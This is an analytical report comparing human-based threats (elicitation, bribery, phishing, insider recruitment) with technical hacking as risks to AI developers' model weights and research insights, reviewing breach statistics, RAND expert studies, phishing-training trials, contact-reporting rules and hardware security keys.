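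Deliberate abuse of access by insiders, a category called privilege misuse, made up 8 per cent of breaches in the 2024 edition and 3 per cent in the 2026 edition. The 2024 edition covered 10,626 breaches, according to SANS's *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity* (2024), and the 2026 edition covered 22,000, so the number of cases fell less sharply than the share, from about 850 to about 660. By the same arithmetic, attackers used software flaws to get into about 6,200 organisations in the 2026 edition, more than nine times as many. The 660 cases also include employees who stole for themselves, so outsiders recruited only some of the insiders involved.

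Verizon also gives a much larger figure for people, with 62 per cent of breaches having a "human element". This category is too broad to show that people are a larger threat than systems. The security company DomainTools lists its main components in the 2025 edition as credential abuse, social actions such as phishing, and error. It therefore includes cases where an employee emails a spreadsheet to the wrong client, with no attacker involved, or an intruder logs in with a password from an old leak.

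SANS, a security-training organisation, reports, however, that Verizon removed malicious insiders from the figure in 2024. Unless Verizon has since put them back, the 62 per cent excludes cases such as an engineer selling a training recipe to a foreign service. It also excludes elicitation, because people don't report conversations that seemed harmless as breaches.

Most attackers in these data wanted money, and 48 per cent of the breaches involved ransomware. Spies might prefer other methods. Verizon's figures for individual industries allow a rough check, because espionage is much more common in some than in others.

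| Industry | Breaches with an espionage motive | Exploited flaws | Phishing | Credential abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 21% | 34% | 22% | 8% |
| Manufacturing | 15% | 38% | 13% | 11% |
| Finance and insurance | 3% | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| Healthcare | 2% | 20% | 14% | 11% |

Attackers exploited software flaws more often in the two industries with more espionage than in the other two. The opposite would be more likely if spies mostly worked through people instead. But four industries is a very small sample, and they may differ in other ways, such as how quickly they install patches. Even in education, most attackers were after money.

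These figures do not separate out AI developers. They also predate the AI models with the strongest hacking skills, so the share for exploited flaws may have risen since.

### What RAND's experts said

Experts who considered AI developers in particular were more worried about attacks through people. In a study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, workshop participants consistently gave human intelligence the highest priority among nine categories of attack. Twenty experts received worksheets for rating methods of attack and defence. Ten of them then met in San Francisco for two days in May 2025, while the other ten contributed remotely. The researchers also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

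Three of the twenty were specialists in human intelligence attacks, and they could have ranked their own subject higher. Opinions did follow people's backgrounds on another question. Participants from the intelligence community mostly considered expensive physical protections, such as soundproofing, essential against states, while some from traditional cyber security doubted they were worth the cost.

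However, the three specialists probably did not take part in the workshop or interviews. The researchers labelled speakers by role, and the list of roles does not include human intelligence. According to a note, the list omits some kinds of expertise because the analysis excluded people who had only filled in worksheets. If the three specialists were among those people, security engineers, managers and others reached the same view without their input.

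The specialists could still have influenced the numerical ratings. If the researchers converted the share of "yes" answers evenly into a score from 1 to 5, three people out of twenty could move a score by at most 0.6 points. That is enough to reorder two categories with close scores, but not to turn a minor threat into a major one.

Only one participant was an AI researcher, which is a more serious weakness. AI researchers are best placed to judge how much of a training method can be explained in a conversation, and therefore whether a stranger could learn it over dinner. Other participants may have had relevant experience, since some had more than one area of expertise.

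The ratings are a poor measure of likelihood. Experts answered only yes or no when asked whether an attack was feasible, and the researchers combined their answers into the five-point score, so it shows how many experts thought the attack could work. If all twenty believed that an amateur could get a researcher to reveal too much, the attack would score 5 even if each of them expected it to succeed once in fifty attempts.

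Readers also can't check how far ahead human intelligence was. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues refer to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix contains no scores and deals with compartmentalisation, which means dividing sensitive work so that each person can reach only the part they need. Some technical routes did well too. Experts thought even amateurs could exploit misconfigurations and exposed credentials, and attacks through poisoned software components scored highly for every class of attacker.

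The study is therefore good evidence that experienced security staff worry about people giving away insights, but much weaker evidence about how often this happens. The workshop also took place before AI models made their largest recent advances in hacking.

### RAND's odds for bribery, extortion and placement

RAND's 2024 study of model weights used the same scale to estimate the chances of success for attacks through people and attacks through software flaws. The table gives its estimates for the main attacks through people.

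| Human route | Amateur (OC1) | Lone professional (OC2) | Crime syndicate or insider (OC3) | Standard state operation (OC4) | Top-priority state operation (OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribes and cooperation | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Extortion | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
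| Candidate placement | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |

RAND rated 38 attack methods, and none scored higher than social engineering for any class of attacker. Unpatched software tied with it in every class except OC3, where social engineering scored one band higher. By these estimates, deceiving an employee is at least as effective as exploiting any software flaw.

For a standard state operation, recruitment looks less attractive than a technical attack. Bribing or pressuring someone has a 60–80 per cent chance of producing useful results, compared with over 80 per cent for exploiting unpatched software, a zero-day or a poisoned component. Placing a candidate inside the organisation is harder still. For top-priority operations, all these methods are in the highest band, so the scores can't show which one a state would choose.

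Each score describes the most capable attacker in the class, and OC3 includes insiders. This may partly explain why the odds for bribery and cooperation jump between OC2 and OC3, since a disgruntled engineer who already wants to help an outsider needs little persuading.

RAND found that experts disagreed widely about human intelligence, and only two of the 32 it interviewed specialised in insider threats. The one-band difference between bribery and hacking is therefore weak evidence about which threat is larger. RAND would also count a bribe as a success if an employee who cannot copy the weights handed over only a useful password, although the attacker would still have to complete the theft by technical means.

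RAND's 2024 study gave amateurs at most a 20 per cent chance of bribing anyone, but the experts in its 2026 study considered human routes highly feasible for them. The apparent disagreement arises partly because the later study added elicitation and former employees. An amateur who can't afford a bribe can still talk to a researcher at a party. The later study also asked whether an attack was feasible, which is a lower bar than a good chance of success.

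### How the risk grows with the number of people

A secret that many people know has many ways to leak. Suppose N people know a training method, and each has the same chance q of giving it away in a given year, independently of the others. As with an attacker who writes to several employees, one failure is enough. The chance that at least one person gives the secret away is:

1 − (1 − q)^N

If q is 0.1 per cent, the yearly chance of a leak is about 26 per cent if 300 people know the secret, but only 2 per cent if 20 do. If an outsider has a 10 per cent chance per year of stealing the same secret by technical means, the human route is the larger threat when more than about 105 people know it.

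All these numbers are assumptions. The next table shows what happens with other values of q and with a higher technical risk.

| Yearly chance per person (q) | Leak with 20 people | Leak with 300 people | Leak with 1,000 people | People needed to exceed a 10% technical risk | People needed to exceed a 30% technical risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% | 10% | 1,054 | 3,567 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 26% | 63% | 106 | 357 |
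| 1% | 18% | 95% | over 99.9% | 11 | 36 |

The result depends heavily on q. At 0.01 per cent, more than a thousand people would have to have the secret before they became the larger risk, while at 1 per cent a small team would be enough. No published study gives a value of q for AI companies.

Herbig's data on American spies allow a rough check on how common deliberate espionage is. She found 67 people who began spying between 1990 and 2015, or fewer than three a year. Several million Americans hold security clearances, so the rate is roughly one in a million per year. Even if 99 out of every 100 spies escaped notice, it would be only about 0.01 per cent a year.

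A q of 0.1 per cent is plausible only if AI staff are much more likely to spy than officials with security clearances, or if most leaks are not deliberate. The second seems more likely, because far more people can be drawn into saying too much or tricked into giving up a login than would knowingly work for a foreign service. Former employees who take a method to a rival would raise q further, though a company may see that as ordinary competition rather than theft.

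The ranking also depends on the assumption that each person's risk is independent. Suppose no foreign service targets the company in nine years out of ten, and in the tenth a determined campaign raises each person's chance of causing a leak to 1 per cent. The average chance per person is still 0.1 per cent a year. But with 300 people, the average yearly chance of a leak falls from 26 per cent to about 9.5 per cent, because the risk is concentrated in one year. That is slightly below the assumed technical risk, so the ranking changes.

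Differences between employees matter much less. In the extreme case, 299 people would never leak the secret and one would do so with a probability of 30 per cent. The average would again be 0.1 per cent, and the chance of a leak would be 30 per cent instead of 26 per cent.

Attackers also have limited time. A recruiter who can cultivate only five people a year, with a 2 per cent chance of success with each, has about a 10 per cent chance of recruiting at least one. That chance is about the same whether 20 or 300 people know the secret, unless a larger group makes it easier to find somebody willing. The formula therefore fits mass phishing and careless talk better than patient recruitment.

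Finally, the technical risk may grow as more people learn the secret. If each of them keeps notes on a laptop, every new person gives hackers another computer to attack. If hackers have a 0.05 per cent chance per year of stealing the notes from any given laptop, the technical risk for 300 people is 14 per cent per year. In that case, whichever risk is higher per person, technical or human, is higher for a team of any size.

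The assumption of a fixed technical risk therefore suits centrally stored weights better than insights. But few people need to be able to copy the weights. If 20 people can copy them and q is 0.1 per cent, the human risk is 2 per cent, well below the assumed technical risk of 10 per cent.

### The best argument for each side

The case for ranking technical compromise as the larger threat is that attackers can repeat it cheaply, from abroad, against many companies at once. Defenders are also falling behind. Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the security flaws on a US government list of those that attackers are known to exploit, down from 38 per cent a year earlier. The median time to fix one rose from 32 to 43 days, and the typical organisation had 50 per cent more of them to fix. AI is likely to make such flaws easier to find and exploit.

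A company can also lose data through a supplier, even if its own security is sound. Third parties were involved in 48 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's data, a rise of 60 per cent on the previous edition. Intruders are publicly known to have got into AI companies' systems several times, while no court has found that a foreign state recruited an employee of a frontier AI developer.

One argument for treating recruitment and deception of staff as the larger threat is that once a company fixes the flaws in its systems, attackers will look for an employee instead. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a hypothetical company at the highest security level, where two research teams share no network, buildings or suppliers. A hacker who took over one team's computers would learn nothing about the other team's work. He would have to recruit or coerce somebody on that other team, or break into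 its building.

Technical defences also can't stop researchers from telling others what they know. Breach statistics don't count leaks through conversation, so the low figures for insiders are poor evidence that such leaks are rare.

Both arguments can be right about different companies. A spy has little reason to spend a year befriending an engineer at a company that patches slowly and keeps passwords in shared files, but the engineer may be the easiest target left at a company with excellent technical security. Frontier developers are likely to be better protected than the average company in Verizon's data, so people probably account for a larger share of their risk than of the breaches in that data.

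### A verdict by asset and attacker

The table gives the larger threat for each combination of asset and attacker. It counts deception of staff as a human threat and leaves out employees who steal on their own initiative.

| What the attacker wants | Amateurs and lone professionals (OC1–OC2) | Crime syndicates (OC3) | States (OC4–OC5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Technical, though success is unlikely | Technical, by a small margin | Technical for most operations; too close to call for top-priority ones |
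| Algorithmic insights | Human, by a small margin | Human, by a small margin | Human |
| Internal access | About equal | About equal | About equal |

Hacking is a larger threat to weights than recruiting or deceiving staff, mainly because few employees can copy the weights. An attacker who deceives any other employee still has to get through the systems that protect them, while a flaw in those systems may let him avoid the staff. The margin is small for crime syndicates, since RAND rated social engineering above every software flaw for the category that includes them (OC3). A top-priority state operation has the resources to try everything, and would probably combine an insider with hacking.

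Any attacker can seek insights through conversation, without breaking into anything. Conversation has only a small advantage over hacking for amateurs and criminals, who can often get the same insights from notes on an unpatched laptop and may not know which questions to ask. The advantage is larger for states, which have trained officers and can wait. Even with states, most of the risk involving staff probably comes from elicitation and deception rather than recruitment, though a recruited researcher could do more damage than a single conversation.

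The evidence conflicts on which route to internal access is the larger threat. Exploited flaws lead in Verizon's data, while social engineering is level or ahead in RAND's scores. The two are so close that a company would be wrong to neglect either.

Undetected cases could change parts of this conclusion. In Verizon's data, break-ins through flaws outnumber insider misuse by about nine to one. If companies detected 45 per cent of those break-ins but only 5 per cent of insider misuse, the true numbers would be about equal. A gap that large is possible because insiders use access the company gave them, while intruders have to do things that employees normally don't.

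But advanced hacking groups are also hard to find, and most go undiscovered for years, according to RAND. Better detection could therefore reveal more cases of either threat, and nobody knows which count would rise more.

This problem affects the conclusion about weights less, because copying terabytes tends to leave traces whether a hacker or an employee does it. Insights may leak or be stolen without leaving traces, so a developer whose rival suddenly adopts the same training method might never find out whether a researcher talked, an intruder read her notes, or the rival had the same idea independently.

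## Training, warnings and reporting by staff

Besides the story of the playground stranger, OpenAI's security trainers tell staff about a US diplomat in Russia, according to Mint, which carried the Wall Street Journal's report. A foreign intelligence service sent a blonde woman with champagne to his hotel room. When he turned her down, it sent a red-haired woman, and then a young man. The story is meant to teach staff that a service may keep trying after a refusal, and that they could be targets too.

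In the briefings, OpenAI also tells employees not to wear its logo outside the office and to use screen filters on public transport so that other passengers can't read their screens. They should also wipe whiteboards after meetings, in case somebody has recruited kitchen or cleaning staff. OpenAI often repeats these rules, including on Slack. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings, though the Journal's sources gave no details.

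Wiping a whiteboard protects the training method written on it even if no one recognises a spy. The stories help only if an employee notices that a pleasant conversation has turned to her work, and then changes the subject or tells someone. None of the three companies has published an evaluation of its briefings. They could easily check whether staff follow some of the rules, for instance by counting unwiped whiteboards before and after a reminder. Testing how staff treat a friendly stranger is much harder, so the best evidence on security training comes from phishing.

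### Phishing training at work

Many employers send their staff simulated phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link sees a web page that explains the mistake and how to avoid it next time. Researchers call this embedded training and can test it by randomly choosing some employees not to see the explanation.

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) studied staff at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a study done with a company in logistics, finance and transport. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) reports a shorter follow-up trial to find out which part of the training matters. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested courses that staff at an American financial technology company took before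 any phishing email arrived.

| Trial | Staff | Simulated emails per person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | 8 in eight months | Trained staff clicked less, by 1.7 percentage points |
| Lain and colleagues, long trial | 14,733 | 8 in 15 months | Trained staff clicked on about 6.1% of emails, others on 5.2% |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | 1 | Trained staff clicked on 10.5%, others on 9.8%; no significant difference |
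| Lain and colleagues, short trial | 4,554 | 3 in six weeks | Fewer trained staff entered a password again after a first mistake |

The difference of 1.7 percentage points means that trained employees were 9.5 per cent less likely to click. This effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the differences between emails. Under 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a supposed Outlook password message, while 31 per cent clicked on one about holiday policy. If training lowered each person's chance of being deceived from 10 to 8.3 per cent, an attacker who wrote to ten people would still have a 58 per cent chance of deceiving at least one of them, down from 65 per cent.

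Few people received much training in this trial. Only those who clicked saw the explanation, more than half of the visits to it ended within ten seconds, and staff completed 24 per cent of the sessions. Those who completed an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to click later than those who received one but did not finish it. More careful people may be more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues think this is not the whole explanation, because people who finished a plain text version did no better afterwards. But answering every question in the exercise takes more effort than scrolling to a button in the text version, so people who finished the exercise may have been more careful to begin with.

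All staff at the medical centre also had to take a yearly security course with a large section on phishing. Those who had finished it in the past month clicked about as often as those who had not taken it for over a year.

In the 15-month trial, embedded training seems to have done harm. Trained staff entered passwords or took other dangerous steps 2,730 times, 27 per cent more than the 2,155 times recorded for the others. Lain and colleagues suspect that the training gave people a false sense of security. In a survey afterwards, 43 per cent of those who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, but only 151 people completed the survey, and not all of them remembered the page.

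The shorter trial is more informative about what training can do. Some staff who failed a test got no lesson, only an email the next morning warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. They did about as well afterwards as those who got the lesson. Among people who fell for at least one of the three test emails, 7.9 per cent of the untreated group fell for all three, compared with 0.7 per cent of those given the lesson and 1.5 per cent of those given the warning. These were only about ten people, one person and two people respectively, so the exact percentages mean little.

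Lain and colleagues conclude that the training's benefit comes from the reminder rather than the content. Most of the 25 employees they interviewed had closed the training page without reading it, and several who had failed repeatedly knew the usual signs of phishing. They blamed time pressure and the number of emails. The longer trial may have found no benefit because its emails came months apart and the reminder wore off in between. If Lain and colleagues are right, OpenAI's frequent Slack messages may do more good than its training sessions, although nobody has tested whether reminders about strangers in cafes work.

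Rozema and Davis present their result as further evidence that training fails, but it is weaker evidence than the sample of 12,511 suggests. Only 462 people went without the course, because the company needed nearly everyone to take it. With a comparison group that small, the true effect could be anything from a fall of about two percentage points to a rise of three and a half, so the trial cannot rule out the small benefit found at the medical centre.

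The two courses may also have helped with the hardest emails, which had few visible errors and a subject close to the recipient's work. Training's effect on clicks was better for hard emails than for easy ones by more than nine percentage points. Part of that gap arose because trained staff clicked on easy emails more often than untrained staff did, so the benefit on hard emails was smaller than the gap. Even a smaller benefit would matter to AI companies, because a spy is more likely to send a hard email than an easy one. But fewer than 200 untrained people can have received a hard email, so another trial would need to confirm the effect.

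Early results can overstate the effect of training. A poster by Rozema and Davis (2025), *Does Phishing Training Work?*, apparently based on about the first 4,000 participants, put the increase in reporting from interactive training at 37 per cent. In the full sample, reporting rose from 8.9 to 9.9 per cent of recipients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Why quiz scores improve more than behaviour

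Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) reached a more favourable verdict in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, which combined the results of 69 studies. They measured effects in standard deviations, which makes quiz scores and click rates comparable. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| What the studies measured | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
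|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.75 | 0.58 to 0.92 |
| Knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour | 1.02 | 0.58 to 1.46 |
| Behaviour | 0.36 | −0.09 to 0.80 |

Training clearly improves what people know and intend to do, but the interval for its effect on behaviour runs from slight harm to a large benefit. An effect of 0.36 would be useful if real, since it would cut a click rate of 10 per cent to about 5.5 per cent. The effect at the medical centre, converted to the same unit, is only about 0.06.

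The favourable overall average depends on what researchers measured. According to *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, on the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog, 48 of the studies measured knowledge, attitudes or intentions, and 33 measured behaviour, sometimes by asking people what they did. The search for studies ended in August 2023, so the average does not include the medical centre trial or the one by Rozema and Davis.

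People taking a quiz know that some of the emails are false, but at work they have to suspect this themselves, among many other emails. Volunteers in laboratory studies also spend longer on the training material than staff do, and in one study that Ho and colleagues cite, they spent 15 minutes on it. An AI company that quizzes its staff after each briefing will therefore probably get good scores, but those scores will be weak evidence of how the same people would answer a deceptive invitation to join a policy committee.

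None of the workplace trials used emails written for a specific person, and none took place at an AI developer. Engineers may be harder to fool than hospital or logistics staff, but they are also more likely to be targeted by attackers who have studied them.

### Warnings on the email itself

A warning shown above a suspicious email reaches staff as they decide how to respond to it. In the 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues randomly assigned staff to three equal groups, which saw a short warning on the simulated emails, a detailed warning with reasons, or no warning. Staff without a warning clicked on about 10.1 per cent of the emails. The short warning reduced this to 3.6 per cent and the detailed one to 3.3 per cent. The difference between the two warnings could be due to chance.

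This effect is far larger than any found in the training trials, and it came from a one-sentence warning. But the conditions were favourable, because the company put these warnings on its simulated emails and not on genuine emails that looked odd, so staff could learn that a warning always meant a fake. In ordinary use, a filter will also flag harmless messages, and people may start to ignore the warnings.

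A warning also depends on software detecting something suspicious. In the July campaign against AI policy experts, the first email was an invitation without a malicious link. A filter could have flagged the sender as new, but most genuine invitations also come from new senders. Software also can't warn staff about an approach made in person, such as a conversation at a playground.

### Deception by phone and in person

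Only a few experiments have tested warnings against deception by voice or face to face. In *The Persuasion and Security Awareness Experiment* (2015), Bullée, Montoya and colleagues had 31 people visit 118 university employees and ask for their office keys. About half of the employees had received information about this kind of trick beforehand. Of these, 37 per cent handed over their keys, compared with 62.5 per cent of the others.

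The 25-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points either way, but it is much larger than the effect of phishing training at the medical centre. Employees may find it easier to connect a recent warning with a visitor's unusual request than with one more email among dozens. More than a third of the informed employees still gave a stranger their keys.

Some of the same researchers tested how long such an effect lasts in *Telephone-Based Social Engineering Attacks* (2016). Callers told 48 employees that their computers were sending spam and asked them to download a program from an unfamiliar website. Of those given no information beforehand, 46 per cent did so, compared with 9 per cent of those informed a week before the call and 55 per cent of those informed two weeks before.

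The results suggest that the protection can fade quickly. It appeared to be gone within two weeks, but each informed group had only about 11 people, so two or three different answers would have changed the result considerably. In studies that Ho and colleagues review, gains on security quizzes also faded, disappearing after one month in one case and after four or five months in others.

*Priming and Warnings Are Not Effective to Prevent Social Engineering Attacks* (Junger, Montoya and Overink, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers asked shoppers in a Dutch town for personal details. Some first answered questions meant to make them think about online crime, and some read a warning not to share such details. Neither the questions nor the warning made people more careful, and there were signs that the warning made them less careful. Overall, 79 per cent gave their email address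 and 43.5 per cent gave half the digits of their bank account number.

The shoppers had no employer to protect and may have trusted a researcher with a questionnaire, so the experiment is weak evidence of how engineers would guard a training method. It does resemble elicitation in that a friendly person asked ordinary questions, and shoppers who had just read a warning did not apply it to the conversation they were having.

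In all three experiments, a stranger made a request within minutes of first contact. Nobody has tested training against a person who spends months befriending an employee. The results give two reasons to expect training to work less well in that case. The employee may have long forgotten the briefing by the time the person asks for something. She also now thinks of the person as a friend, and the briefing warned her about strangers.

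A slow approach has a weakness that a phone call lacks, because it gives the employee dozens of chances to mention the new friend to somebody, and a reminder is likely to arrive during that time. Whether people use those chances is also unknown. An employer could not realistically stage a year-long friendship to find out, but it could test a shorter approach, for example by having a fictitious consultancy offer staff paid work online and counting how many report it.

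The UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) runs a campaign called *Think Before You Link*, which warns people about false profiles on professional networking sites and asks them to report suspicious ones. No public evaluation shows whether people who have seen the campaign accept fewer false profiles as contacts or report more of them.

### How one report protects other staff

The aim of training is for every employee to resist deception. With reporting, one alert employee can protect the others, provided that the company reacts before they are deceived. An attacker who writes to more people is more likely to deceive someone, but also more likely to be reported.

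In the 15-month trial, the company added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages. On average, about 10 per cent of the reports of a simulated email arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20 per cent within 15 minutes and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. Staff reported at a steady rate throughout. Those who used computers for varied office work reported 22 per cent of the simulated emails they received, more than twice the share for other staff.

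Lain and colleagues estimate that if a phishing campaign reached 100 people, the company would probably get a report within five minutes. AI companies also face attackers who write to only a few people. The table applies the 22 per cent rate and the average speeds to smaller numbers of recipients, assuming each person decides independently.

| Recipients | A report within 5 minutes | A report within 30 minutes | Any report |
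|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 21% | 53% |
| 10 | 20% | 55% | 92% |
| 100 | 89% | over 99% | over 99% |

The company will probably hear about an attack with ten recipients, though often too late to protect the first victim, and may never hear about one with only three. The chances of hearing about it are probably lower if the email is carefully tailored, because fewer people would find it suspicious.

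Reports also need to arrive before anyone clicks. Rozema and Davis looked at 17 simulated phishing emails that were each reported and clicked at least once. For nine of them, the first report came before the first click, typically by about half an hour. A company that leaves reports in a queue until somebody has time to read them would lose most of that time, so it needs software that can withdraw or block similar emails automatically.

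Staff do not have to be very accurate when they report emails. On average, 68 per cent of the reports in the 15-month trial concerned phishing or other malicious emails, but simulated phishing emails raise that figure a lot. Of the 7,191 other emails that staff reported, roughly 18 per cent were dangerous, about half were harmless and a third were spam or newsletters.

The false alarms created little work because software sorted most of the reports. The IT department had to judge only about one and a half reports a day, although more than 21,000 people had the reporting button. The company also learned of attacks its filters had missed. During the last five months, staff reported real phishing emails 918 times. By searching for similar messages, the company linked these reports to 252 campaigns with 28,830 emails, or about 31 emails for every report.

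Companies can encourage reporting by telling employees when they have correctly spotted a malicious email. Employees who received this feedback went on to report more than those who heard back only about false alarms. In the six-week trial by Lain and colleagues, the company promised a box of chocolates for a correct report, but the number of reports did not change. Several employees said in interviews that reporting was simply part of their job.

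Reporting within one company is less effective against a campaign like the one against AI policy experts, because most of their employers may have had only one or two people who could raise the alarm. AI developers would need to share such reports with each other quickly to be as well protected against a small campaign as a large company is against a big one.

### Reporting contacts with outsiders

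A report about a person can protect colleagues in the same way. Suppose a recruiter approaches five researchers at one company in a year, and each has a 30 per cent chance of reporting him. The company then has an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7^5) of hearing about him. If each researcher has only a 10 per cent chance of reporting him, the company's chance falls to 41 per cent. The company also has to realise that a consultant in one report and a conference acquaintance in another may be working together, so all reports should go to the same team.

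Governments make some of these reports compulsory. In the United States, Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which took effect in 2017, requires people with access to classified information to report any unofficial contact with somebody they know or suspect works for a foreign intelligence service. They must also report continuing relationships with foreign citizens that involve affection, personal obligation or intimacy. The second duty matters because an employee may not know that a friend works for a government.

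An AI company could not sensibly copy that rule. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, as Mint notes, so for many employees the rule would cover their families, flatmates and many of their teammates. Security staff would be overwhelmed by reports about harmless friendships. Employees with relatives abroad might also feel under suspicion and be less willing to report real pressure.

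A narrower rule could be based on a contact's behaviour, whatever their nationality. Employees might have to report anyone outside the company who asks about unpublished work, offers money or favours without a clear reason, or wants to keep the acquaintance secret. This rule would also cover an American consultant collecting information for a foreign service, as the Louisiana businessman Tai Shen Kuo did among his friends. It would miss skilled elicitation, because employees would not notice the questions they were supposed to report.

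The evidence for rules on reporting contacts comes from past cases, not experiments. People close to the convicted spies in Project Slammer often had something to report, and so did Rhodes after Soviet officers blackmailed him in Moscow. These cases do not show that a rule would have made any of them speak, and the government agencies involved already had security rules. Cases in which a prompt report ended an approach rarely become public, so the benefit could be larger than the known cases suggest.

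### Why punishment can suppress reports

Reporting is hardest for employees with the most to lose, such as one who would have to confess to earlier favours for a recruiter to report the next request. The recruiter can encourage her to think that silence is safer. Fear of punishment also kept some of the spies in Project Slammer from coming forward.

Evidence from phishing is less direct. In the 15-month trial, only 6 per cent of the staff who had entered a password or taken another dangerous step reported the email immediately afterwards. Most of the others probably had not realised their mistake, so the figure does not show how many were afraid to report it. Of those who did report, 96 per cent also ticked a box to say that they had opened the link or attachment. People who recognise a mistake can therefore be willing to admit it when doing so takes one click.

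In the six-week trial, the threat of compulsory training reduced repeated mistakes, but this may not justify punishing staff who fall for real attacks. In a simulation, the employer automatically learns who has submitted the login form on the false page, but after a real attack it may depend on the employee to report it. Lain and colleagues did not test whether the threat made people less willing to do that.

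A penalty for mistakes can reduce their number and still leave the company worse off if it discourages reporting. Hidden mistakes do more harm, because an intruder nobody has reported can keep using a compromised account. If staff make 100 serious mistakes a year and report half, 50 stay hidden. If a penalty cuts the mistakes to 80 but staff then report only 20 per cent, 64 stay hidden. These numbers are invented, and a mild penalty might discourage reporting less.

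A company can make it easier for staff to speak up by promising not to punish honest mistakes that they report promptly. The promise should also cover small favours that came before the report, or it will not help someone who realises only after several meetings that a new friend is trying to recruit them. It need not protect an engineer who has knowingly sold a training recipe.

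## Phishing-resistant login and identity checks

Unlike training and reporting, a hardware key or passkey can protect an account even when nobody notices the deception. A hardware key is a small device that usually plugs into a computer's USB port. A passkey does the same job with a phone or laptop the employee already has. Both use a login standard called FIDO2.

### Why a false login page gains nothing

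When an employee registers a key with a website, the key creates a secret number and a matching public number for that site alone. The secret number stays on the key. The site stores the public number, which it can use to check signatures made with the secret one but not to produce them. A login then takes four steps:

1. The site sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the key, along with the address of the site it is connected to.
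3. The key finds the secret number for that address and signs the challenge once the employee touches the key.
4. The site checks the signature and lets her in.

On a fake page, the login fails at the third step. The page may look perfect, and the attacker may even forward a challenge from the real site, but the browser gives the key the fake page's address, and the key has no secret number for that address. The employee can't reveal the secret number by accident, because she has never seen it.

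A code from a text message or an app has no such link to an address, so the fake OneDrive page used against AI policy experts could pass one on to Microsoft. App codes typically change every 30 to 60 seconds, which is long enough for software to forward them, and codes sent by text may work for hours. The US standards agency NIST therefore does not classify any typed code as phishing-resistant. Its definition requires protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person logging in.

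### What Google found

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) covers real attacks on ordinary Google accounts in early 2018. Google asks for extra proof of identity when a login looks suspicious. The study includes 300,000 such checks on automated bots, 50,867 on phishers who had stolen a working password, and 453 on attackers who had targeted 214 particular accounts. The table shows how often each kind of check kept the attacker out. Margins of error are given in brackets where they exceed five percentage points.

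| Extra check | Automated bots | Bulk phishing | Targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key | 100% (±25) | 100% (±28) | 2 of 2 |
| Prompt on the user's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% (±9) |
| Code from an app | 100% | 94% (±7) | Too few cases |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% (±6) |
| Naming the user's phone number | 100% (±16) | 26% | 50% (±20) |
| Naming the last login location | 100% (±28) | 10% | Too few cases |

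Text-message codes did well against bulk phishing but failed about one time in four against targeted attacks. Prompts did better, possibly because they show the user which device is trying to log in and from where. These rates are for single checks, and a determined attacker tries again. If each text-message check has an independent 76 per cent chance of stopping him, an attacker who tries three times has a 56 per cent chance of getting through at least once.

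The perfect score for security keys is much weaker evidence than it looks. The margin of error implies that only about 12 phishing attempts involved a key. Text-message codes, which stop 96 per cent of phishing, would have had about a 61 per cent chance of stopping all 12 as well. Thomas and Moscicki (2019) reported in *New research*, on Google's security blog, that no user who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing, but the study's sample contained just two targeted attacks on accounts with keys.

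Security keys can also inconvenience genuine users. Among people who had already turned on two-step login, 67 per cent passed a security-key check, while 82 per cent passed a text-message code check. Nearly everyone who tried the key succeeded, so the others must have skipped the check or given up. An employer has to offer those people another way to log in, which an attacker can also request.

Google's own workforce provides a larger test. In early 2017 the company began requiring all of its more than 85,000 staff to log in with security keys instead of codes from an app. In July 2018 it told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that it had had no reported or confirmed account takeovers since then. If phishers had taken over the account of one employee in 10,000 each year, there would have been about 13 cases in those 18 months.

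Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the record has other weaknesses. Google did not say how many takeovers it had suffered when staff used app codes, so outsiders cannot calculate the improvement. Other security measures may have contributed, and Google could only count the takeovers it had discovered. A basic key cost $20 at the time, so a company with 3,000 employees could have given each of them two for $120,000.

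### One campaign against two companies

In the summer of 2022, attackers sent text messages to staff at Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, and Twilio, which provides messaging services. The messages linked to copies of each company's staff login page. When Cloudflare (2022) investigated, it found evidence on the attackers' server that they were also targeting Twilio, whose *Incident Report* (2022) describes the attack there.

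| | Cloudflare | Twilio |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | To at least 76 employees in under a minute | Hundreds, to current and former employees |
| Staff who entered login details | Three | "Some" |
| Second check at login | Hardware key | Not stated |
| Outcome | No systems compromised | Attackers reached data of 209 customers and accounts of 93 users of its Authy login app |

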